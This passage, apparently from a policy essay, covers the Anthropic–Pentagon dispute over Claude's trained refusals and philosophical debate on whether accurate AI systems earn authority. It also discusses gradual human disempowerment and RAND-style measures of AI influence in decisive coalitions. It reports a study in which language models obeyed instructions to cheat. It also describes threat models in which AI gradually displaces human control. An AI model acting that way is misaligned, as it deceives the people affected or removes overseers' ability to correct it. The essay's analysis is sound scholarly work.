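Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it thinks Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. No ministry could use a model that sent files to a newspaper whenever it suspected a crime. However, a model that is allowed to refuse orders but not to disclose them gives the public only part of the protection that staff give. Staff can also alert the public by leaving, as Richardson and Ruckelshaus did over Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

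The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibited using the models to erode participation in civic processes. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets. Whether a model refuses a government's instructions therefore depends on where its developer sets those boundaries and whether the training works.

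Early evidence on whether AI models would refuse improper orders was discouraging. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people and language models carried out instructions in tasks where cheating earned money. The models obeyed instructions to cheat outright far more often than the people did. Explicit prohibitions on cheating reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were small, so newer models could respond differently to an order as serious as breaking up a parliament.

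Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. A leader who needs 1,000 officials has to win over 1,000 people who differ in what they will refuse to do. If the leader uses 1,000 copies of a model instead, a wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on the rest, and the leader can keep trying new wordings without any copy resigning. But if the training holds, every copy will refuse, which would make them a more reliable check on the leader than any army. Either way, that check now depends on the company that trained the model, and a government may see that company as a rival for control.

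### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government came to see Anthropic that way in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

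Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to the Pentagon. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and kill people by itself. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. He wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he wasn't questioning the military's expertise in its own operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

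The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

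A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had stated that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but defends the Pentagon's principle that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

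According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means.

Anthropic had influence before it delivered a model, through training, and afterwards, through its choice of whether to supply a newer one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention experienced the effects of training in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its staff's requests until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. The company's general choices limited what a public health agency could do, even though nobody at Anthropic had considered and rejected those particular requests.

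### Two courts, two answers

The courts disagreed partly because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the law at issue in her case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", didn't fit. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. As evidence that officials didn't truly fear sabotage, she cited Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it wants.

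In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), upholding the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court relied instead on the training and on updates that Anthropic might provide.

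Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not consider a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposes a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

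The majority's reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that models will refuse orders that staff would have refused. If trained refusals make a supplier a security risk, suppliers have a reason to remove them. The Pentagon could reply that it wants Claude only for lawful uses, so it would lose nothing if the model refused to help with a coup. But a model that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful, and a president's lawyers may disagree with the company that trained it.

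Each side has a fair point about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, which supports Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto. But a president who can punish any supplier that refuses doesn't need to persuade suppliers to cooperate. Former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case. If software replaces officials, engineers at these companies may be among the few people left whose refusal would matter.

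The dispute also bears on whether Claude is an actor or a tool. In March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In late September, more than three weeks after the deadline, myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* still described the removal as continuing. The delay fits the observation by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues that AI becomes hard to remove once an institution builds its procedures around it. But the obstacles were contracts, software and habits. Nothing suggests that Claude resisted, and the struggle for control was between people.

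### Who gets the strongest models?

A firm's bargaining power depends on how far its model is ahead of the next best one. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to a government and a rival's is worth 95. The government will accept restrictions that reduce the best model's value by up to 5, and beyond that it will switch. If the rival's model is worth only 60, the government will accept restrictions that reduce the value by up to 40. Anthropic's lead was evidently small enough for the Pentagon to do without its model when the two split in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

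In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it first offered to selected partners for defending computer systems. The government had found a substitute for Claude but apparently had none for Mythos. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

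Firms also decide who may use a model. According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI now hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. A company that did so could use them for its own research and strategy while governments worked with weaker ones. Officials would also struggle to regulate or bargain over abilities they had never seen.

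A government still has powers that no company has. It can tax a firm, search its offices, restrict its supply of chips or compel it to sell, as Hegseth threatened to do. But officials need to know what the firm has built to use these powers well, and the firm's own staff know that best. Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, though Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Withholding a model also increases the firm's lead, whatever the reason.

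## Does better performance give a right to decide?

Ministers, officials and AI companies can gain control over a decision without having any right to make it. But some philosophers think competence can justify authority. If they are right, officials may owe it to the public to defer to a system that does their work better.

Suppose a river is about to flood two towns, Hillford and Marsham, and the government has enough pumps and barriers to protect only one. For ten years, a system has predicted flood damage more accurately than any ministry. The case for letting it choose the town runs as follows:

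1. Governments should make decisions as well as they can, because people suffer from bad ones.
2. On some kinds of question, a system makes better decisions than any available official.
3. Whoever or whatever makes the best decisions on a kind of question should have the right to decide it.
4. Therefore, the system should have the right to decide those questions.

The philosopher David Estlund set out a similar argument about human experts to reject it. Danaher adapts it to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He notes that the argument can start from experts who know best about only a few decisions, even if they aren't wiser than everyone else in general.

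Anyone who denies that better performance gives a right to decide has to justify the additional mistakes. If a system decides 90 of 100 benefit claims correctly and an officer decides 80 correctly, keeping the officer in charge means ten more wrong decisions. Some families will go without money they were entitled to, and they could fairly ask what they gained from having a person decide.

### Authority as a service

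The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of something like premise 3. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority exists to serve the people under it. For example, a mother in Marsham has good reason to get her children out before the water arrives. Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", an evacuation order normally has authority over her if she is more likely to get them out by obeying it than by watching the river herself.

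On Raz's view, a legitimate order replaces the mother's own weighing of the reasons for leaving or staying, whereas Lange treats a system's verdict as one strong reason among others. But Raz left open whether an order still binds people when it is clearly wrong. He pointed out that some mistakes are obvious without redoing the work. If exactly one number in a long column is a decimal fraction and the rest are whole, for example, a whole-number total must be wrong. Similarly, the mother doesn't need to understand the flood model to see that the route she was ordered to take crosses a bridge that is already under water.

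Raz's test suits narrow systems because it applies separately to each subject and each person. He thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, or over a villager on the care of a river she has lived beside all her life. An evacuation order might therefore bind a newcomer to Marsham but not her elderly neighbour. Lawmakers can't easily write rules that vary from person to person, which is one reason political authority is harder to justify than good advice.

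People also need a way to know whether an authority passes the test. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's theory for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Anyone can check the flood system by comparing its past forecasts with the damage that followed, but a claimant can't check a fraud-scoring system in this way because they can't find out how many of the people it flagged were honest.

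Even so, Raz's test gives no clear answer about which town to protect, because the mother in Marsham and a shopkeeper in Hillford have opposite personal reasons. Raz could reply that both also have a moral reason to support a fair choice, and that they should follow whoever is best at finding it. But the system's record concerns damage, and nobody has measured how often the system finds the fair choice.

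Other philosophers doubt that good results could ever be enough. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test is inadequate for political authority, which depends partly on how a government reaches its decisions. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Raz revised parts of his theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) in response to critics. Under the later version, authority also requires that deciding the matter well be more important than deciding it for oneself. A person may reasonably choose her own husband even if a system would choose better, and a community might likewise want to make some of its own laws.

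### Rule by the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the people who are subject to bad decisions. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man of murder, most people would say that the state had no right to enforce the verdict. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan argues that the same principle applies to elections, where voters impose their choices on everybody else and often know very little about politics. He therefore defends experiments with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

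Brennan's principle takes authority away from the incompetent without giving it to the most competent. This lets him avoid premise 3, but it also weakens the case for the flood system, because an official who is right 80% of the time doesn't become incompetent when the system is right 90% of the time.

The standard of competence can rise, though. A doctor who diagnoses a tumour by touch today, with a scanner next door, is negligent, although a doctor who did so in 1950 was not. An official who ignored the best flood forecast would be similarly negligent. Brennan's principle therefore gives officials a duty to consult a better system, and perhaps a duty to follow it on questions of fact. It would justify removing officials from the decision only if they kept deciding incompetently after seeing the forecast.

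### Predicting the flood and choosing the town

Premise 2 says that the system makes better decisions, but so far it has only made better predictions. Suppose it predicts the following damage if each town goes unprotected:

| | Hillford | Marsham |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | £90 million | £50 million |
| Homes flooded | 400 | 1,000 |

A government that wants to limit the cost should protect Hillford, and one that wants to keep people in their homes should protect Marsham. Let *h* be the value the government puts on sparing a household the hardship of losing its home, on top of the damage to property. It should protect Marsham if:

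50 million + 1,000*h* > 90 million + 400*h*

This simplifies to *h* > £66,667. No measurement of rain or river levels can show whether a household's hardship is worth more than that. If the developers told the system to minimise the cost of damage, they set *h* to zero, and the system would send the pumps to Hillford because of that choice.

Accurate forecasts still matter a great deal, because they can change what an official should do even when she supplies the value herself. Suppose the ministry's older method put the damage in Hillford at only £65 million. The government should then protect Marsham whenever *h* exceeds £25,000. An official who values the hardship at £40,000 would choose Marsham on the old forecast and Hillford on the better system's forecast.

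In May 2011, the Mississippi threatened to flood Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people. Major General Michael Walsh ordered US Army engineers to blow up a levee on the opposite bank, which lowered the river but flooded about 130,000 acres of farmland in Missouri. The state had sued to prevent this and lost. Walsh relied on forecasts to decide when to act, but his right to flood the land came from a plan Congress had approved in 1928, and the government had long ago paid landowners for permission. A more accurate forecast would have improved his timing without adding to that right.

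The political philosopher Thomas Christiano generalises this division of labour. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose the aims of government and leave experts to work out the means. On this view, Parliament could set *h* and let the system calculate where the pumps should go.

The division isn't always clean, because predictions involve value choices too. The developers had to decide whether "damage" includes illness, lost wages or a ruined graveyard. They also had to decide whether it is worse to underestimate a flood or overestimate it, a similar choice to setting the threshold for refusing a benefit claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgments. Officials can still ask developers to list these choices and show how different ones would change the forecast.

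A system might also predict people's values. Brennan describes a "simulated oracle" that would use survey data to estimate what voters would want if they were better informed. This estimate could help a minister who has no time to hold a vote. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a community should use an AI's account of the community's collective judgment to understand itself, and that making the account binding would disempower people. An estimate made before a debate may also miss changes in voters' views during it.

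Lazar describes a real case in which the companies that built a technology also made the value choice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, apps that traced contacts between phones could work properly only through software from Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help health officials trace contacts by hand. Lazar argues that power needs a good purpose, a proper procedure and the right people in charge, and that the choice belonged to democratic health authorities even if the companies balanced privacy and public health correctly.

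### Objections that rested on human failings

Some of the best-known arguments against rule by experts rest partly on how bad human experts are, so they are weaker when an AI system has a good record.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and diverse group can make better decisions than a few experts. One reason is that people's mistakes can cancel out. For numerical predictions, the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance (spread) of their predictions. Suppose a flood will cause £100 million of damage, and three officials predict £70 million, £110 million and £150 million. Their average squared error is about 1,167 and the variance is about 1,067, so the squared error of the group's average is 100. The group's average of £110 million is off by £10 million, while the officials are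 off by £30 million on average.

A system that predicts £95 million is still closer to the true figure than the officials, whose average is £110 million. The officials may be able to improve its forecast, since averaging the two figures gives £102.5 million, which is closer than either. But if the officials' average had been £80 million, averaging the two would have been less accurate than using the system's prediction alone. Whether a group adds anything has to be tested by experiment, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever did better alone.

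Another of Landemore's arguments holds up better. She argues that nobody knows in advance what problems a government will face or who will be good at solving them, so including everyone in decisions is safest. This is a strong reason not to hand a whole government to one kind of expert, but it has little force against a system that has answered the same question about every flood for ten years.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl argued against what he called guardianship, the rule by wise guardians that Plato wanted. Its supporters have to find guardians who combine moral understanding, technical knowledge and enough virtue not to abuse their position, and Dahl doubted that anyone could. The flood system has the technical knowledge, at least about floods. It has no family ties in Hillford that could bias it, but the people who run it may.

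The flood system's record doesn't answer Dahl's point about moral understanding. He argued that even choices that seem technical often involve judgments about risk. Suppose one plan will certainly flood 100 homes, while another has a 1% chance of flooding 10,000 and will otherwise flood none. Both plans flood 100 homes on average, so even perfect forecasting doesn't settle which is better, but a community that could not survive the loss of 10,000 homes has a reason to prefer the first.

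Dahl accepted that experts could make decisions. He distinguished delegating a decision, which people can take back, from permanently giving up control of it. A parliament that lets a system decide where the pumps go has not made it a guardian if parliament can take that decision back before the next flood.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund also objected that if a country gave more votes to educated people, they might share prejudices that outweighed their knowledge, including some that nobody had yet identified. This objection is less serious for flood forecasts, because people can check them against actual water levels. It is more serious for a system that learned from a department's past fraud investigations, because the system may have picked up the investigators' prejudices.

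### Objections that remain

Estlund's main objection to rule by experts applies even when the experts are unbiased and right. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Correctly predicting which levee will fail doesn't give a hydrologist the right to order an evacuation, even if she is correct again next year. Estlund thinks nobody has authority over others unless the justification for it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Greater wisdom doesn't meet that condition, because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise, even if some are wiser than others.

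This defeats premise 3, but not the weaker claim that good performance can be a strong reason for a legislature to authorise the use of a system. The right to decide then comes from the legislature, which can attach conditions or withdraw it. Estlund also thinks performance matters, since part of his case for democracy is that it makes better decisions than choosing at random.

Estlund also allows for authority that nobody has agreed to. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses to accept her authority, because that refusal would be wrong. A system that directs an evacuation might have authority on similar grounds for a few hours, but this wouldn't give it a standing right to decide where the government builds flood defences.

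Christiano's objection is that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise, for example by giving each of them a vote. He argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that this is necessary because people disagree about justice and tend to be biased towards their own interests. If a secret formula leaves Marsham to flood, its residents can't tell whether it counted their homes the same as Hillford's. A more accurate formula wouldn't change that, but publishing *h* would help because residents could check that it was the same for both towns.

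A system could sometimes meet Christiano's standard better than officials do. Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that privileged people may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software. But an agency can test a system for bias by running the same file through it twice, changing only the applicant's name, and can publish the results. This is harder to do with an officer, who might remember the file.

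In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that governments and citizens must justify the use of political power with reasons that all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept, at least on constitutional matters and questions of basic justice. He called this public reason. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that algorithmic output that nobody can explain violates this requirement. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that people will see even correct decisions as arbitrary if the system can't justify them in terms they understand.

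How much explanation people need depends on which part of the decision they are questioning. Rawls allowed citizens to rely on the methods and conclusions of science when these are uncontroversial. Few people can follow the equations in a weather model, but they can understand that its forecasts have usually been right. A public record of accurate forecasts may therefore be an acceptable reason to believe that Hillford would suffer £90 million of damage. But neither that record nor the fact that the system chose this option is a reason to save Hillford when doing so harms Marsham.

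Danaher argues that when a government uses a system to look for tax evaders, citizens need to know more than that it picks out the most likely evaders. They must be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail of the calculation. Otherwise, he argues, governments may gradually adopt systems that work well but leave people unable to understand or take part in decisions about their own lives. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to wherever there is space. The method is efficient and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software.

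Danaher's standard is too demanding for flood forecasts, because it would also rule out many scientific models that governments have used for decades. The standard makes more sense for tax audits. A taxpayer who doesn't know why the system picked her can't correct a wrong entry in her file, and she can't check the system's track record against anything as visible as a flood.

Philip Pettit's objection applies even to a system that never makes a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in another person's life. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Marsham's residents are in a similar position if a contractor can alter *h* overnight without telling anyone, however well the contractor has behaved so far.

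In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that people who share equal control over their government can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. Residents of Marsham might see their loss that way if they had a vote on the rule, could challenge its use and knew that it might favour them next time. These safeguards work just as well with a highly accurate system as with a poor one, so they give no reason to prefer the worse forecast. The gap in ability that worries Rost matters less here, because people can still check and replace a system that only predicts floods.

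### What people accept

In surveys, people distinguish between using AI to find things out and letting it govern. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults how much of a role AI should play in various areas. The table gives Pew's wording for five of these areas. About 2,500 people answered each question.

| Area | A big role | A small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
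| "Forecasting the weather" | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| "Searching for fraud in government benefits claims" | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| "Identifying suspects in a crime" | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| "Selecting who should serve on a jury" | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| "Making decisions about how to govern the country" | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |

A "role" could mean anything from proofreading a minister's documents to replacing the minister, so the last row doesn't show how many people would accept AI advice on policy. Pew also asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. The share who said no fell from 63% in August 2024 to 54% in June 2025. The share who said yes stayed at 13%, and "not sure" responses made up the difference.

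For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament make better decisions than to let "AI or robots" decide instead of them. A later study by the same team in both countries, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), found that people were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so where decisions were complex or left room for discretion.

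These answers might only reflect doubts about whether AI is good enough. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs surveys on AI around the world, tested this by asking people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Most respondents therefore seem to reject premise 3. The project recruited the 1,103 participants online from 69 countries, and two thirds were under 35, so the sample was not representative.

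The same survey suggests that people object more to losing the decision than to involving AI. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% of respondents chose an AI that decides for them, and only 8.4% chose a person who does so. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

Small changes in wording can make the public sound much keener on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the same finding differently, saying that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. If the second version is right, the share who trust the chatbot but not officials could be from 30% to 58%, depending on how many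 people trust both. Neither version shows that people want chatbots to govern them. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a poll that came closer to asking this. A quarter of the 2,500 adults polled in seven European countries in 2019 preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions.

Wider public acceptance would not settle whether AI has a right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats legitimacy as a question of when one party's power over another is morally permissible, and a survey can't measure that. People may accept a system because they wrongly believe it is accurate, or because they have never met anyone it harmed. If Hillford has more residents than Marsham, most people in the area might accept a system that always protects Hillford. People may also reject a system for bad reasons, as when they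 lose faith in an accurate one after a single mistake.

Public opinion still matters in practice. Raz thought that a political authority must be effective to be legitimate, because it can't coordinate people who ignore it. If Marsham's residents stay at home because they don't trust a machine's warning, even an accurate forecast won't protect them. A government can also turn acceptance into authorisation by putting the system to a vote in parliament, where opponents can argue against it and a later majority can reverse the decision.

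## Can control pass from people gradually, and can the shift be measured?

A parliament can take back an AI system's authority only while its votes still change what the government does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this kind of influence without a coup, a new law or an AI that plans to take over. Agencies, companies and voters would hand tasks to AI one after another because it did them better or more cheaply. Each handover might be sensible, but together they could leave people unable to change course.

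### Why governments need people

People influence a government by voting, suing, protesting and writing to officials. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people also have influence because the government can't function without them. It needs them to pay taxes, fight and run its offices, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content even between elections. That reason weakens if AI supplies the money, force and administration.

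*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) bases a similar argument on the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that European rulers made concessions to their subjects in return for taxes and soldiers. A more recent American case fits this pattern. In 1971, while the government could draft men at 18 for the Vietnam War, the states ratified a constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. But young people kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973, so a right can outlast the need that helped create it.

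Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four fifths of the US government's revenue, so it loses money when people lose their jobs. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth would cost it $8 billion. If $80 billion came from automated companies instead and only $20 billion from wages, the same policy would cost it $2 billion, and its financial reason to avoid the policy would be a quarter as strong.

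Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest existing comparison to a government that no longer needs its taxpayers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research that found them less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on broad taxation. Other political scientists dispute that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may find it easier to ignore them, but it won't necessarily do so.

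AI could weaken more kinds of dependence at once than oil does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political power. In the past, people who lost power of one kind could often resist with another, as when poor citizens threatened unrest. AI might replace workers, persuade voters, reduce the need for soldiers and make it cheaper to watch dissidents, all in the same period.

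### Which steps need broad AI ability?

The argument starts with tools that governments already use and ends with a situation no country has experienced. The table separates the steps by how capable AI would have to be.

| Step | AI ability required | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| AI does particular tasks better, faster or more cheaply than officials | Narrow | Already true in some fields, such as forecasting hurricane tracks |
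| Agencies let AI make or shape those decisions | Narrow | Under way, though officials still overrule many scores |
| The government can run with far fewer officials and soldiers | Superiority in many fields, plus reliable autonomous weapons | Some governments plan it for office work; autonomous weapons are still mostly in development |
| Most tax revenue no longer depends on people's work | Broad, covering most paid jobs | Has not happened |
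| The government responds less to the public | No further ability; depends on politics | Disputed, with oil states as the main comparison |
| People cannot regain their influence | Broad enough that the state and economy can't run without AI | No example |

An agency moves from the first step to the second for ordinary reasons, such as a backlog or a budget cut. It may then stop recruiting people for the work, which makes the change harder to undo. But people lose the leverage they have as taxpayers only if AI replaces them across most of the economy, and that depends mostly on private employers. A government could automate its whole benefits department and still depend on taxpayers as much as before.

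Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose control in one area, they lose it in others. For example, a company that earns huge profits with few workers can spend some of that money on lobbying, and a government that relies on the company for revenue and software will hesitate to regulate it. If people also get their news and advice from the company's AI, they may hear few objections to this arrangement. This feedback is the main reason to expect the separate losses to add up to a larger loss of control.

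Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think much of the damage can occur well before AI fully automates human work. For example, officials have long taken a careful letter as a sign that its writer cared about the issue, because it took an evening to write. When AI can write one in seconds, a careful letter is no longer good evidence of this, even if every letter comes from a real person who means it. Officials may then give all letters less weight, so people could lose some influence even if AI can do little more than write well.

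That kind of loss need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes people's influence at a given time, scored from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or eventually regain it. A country under a six-month state of emergency might have a low score for influence but a high chance of recovery. A country where people still vote, but where nobody could run the ministries without one company's AI, might have a high score for influence but a low chance of keeping it. On this definition, people need to be able to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, but they don't need to supervise every action or understand every component.

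Supporters of the argument don't treat permanent loss as certain. Wilbin published an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which one speaker concedes that people might plausibly keep "some small rent forever", meaning a small share of the income from an economy that machines run. Duvenaud expects the change to look very good for the average person in the short run. If he is right, few voters would want to stop it while that was still easy.

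### Counting who can decide

If control shifts in small steps, people need a way to notice. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, proposes one for group decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint decision. The model is built on decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to settle the decision. In a majority vote, for example, a bare majority is a minimal coalition.

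In the UN Security Council, one of the real voting bodies in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members, if abstentions are left aside. A smallest winning group therefore consists of those five and any four of the other ten, which gives 210 groups. Each permanent member is in all 210, while each of the others is in only 84. A system that had to approve every benefit payment would be like a permanent member, since no payment could go out without it.

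Moon and Boudreaux measure how decisive coalitions (groups that can settle a decision) are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people. These measures can change when people leave a decision or when AI systems gain a say in it. Control can also shift when AI chooses which options reach the people who decide.

The following example, which isn't RAND's, shows how the count works. In a committee of five people that votes by simple majority, any three can settle a question, so there are 10 smallest winning groups. The table shows what happens as AI systems get votes.

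| Voters | Votes needed | Smallest winning groups | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 people, 2 AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 people, 3 AIs | 4 | 35 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 3 people, 4 AIs | 4 | 35 | 0 | 34 | 1 |

When the committee adds two AIs, people still outnumber them five to two, but only one in seven of the smallest winning groups is all human. To win without either AI, people need four of the five on their side instead of three. Once there are four AIs and three people, the AIs can win by themselves if they all agree, but the people can't. The people keep some influence as long as the AIs disagree with one another, because most of the smallest winning groups still include both people and AIs.

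Removing people without adding any AI changes a different measure, the number of people needed to decide. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, every smallest winning group is still all human, but two people can now settle a question that used to take three. An auditor who looked only at the share of human members would miss this change.

Counting groups also leaves out how voters behave. Suppose the two AIs on the committee of seven are copies of one model and always vote the same way, while the five people vote yes or no at random. The pair decides the result whenever two or three of the people vote yes, which happens in 20 of 32 cases, or 62.5%. Each person's vote decides the result in 25% of cases, down from 37.5% when only people voted. If the two AIs voted independently, each person's vote would decide the result in about 31% of cases.

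When four of seven voters are copies of one model, the three people never affect the result. The four copies form the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A human dictator and a committee that acts only by unanimous vote also fit that description. The end state therefore means that people have lost control only if few or none of the coalition's members are people.

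The count also depends on how "participant" is defined. A benefits officer who signs every refusal is formally a decisive coalition of one. If she always follows the score on her screen, whoever controls the score has the real authority, and a count based on job titles won't show this.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. Agencies could collect these figures cheaply. Few overrides may only mean that the system is usually right, so agencies could also hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the bail trials did, to see what people decide without it.

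Boudreaux and colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. The same model might only draft letters in one office but refuse claims in another, so an audit would have to examine each office's procedures as well as the model.

### Choosing what people vote on

An AI with no vote can still determine the result if it draws up the shortlist. Suppose, again as an illustration, that five councillors have to choose a site for a clinic, and that they rank the three candidates as follows:

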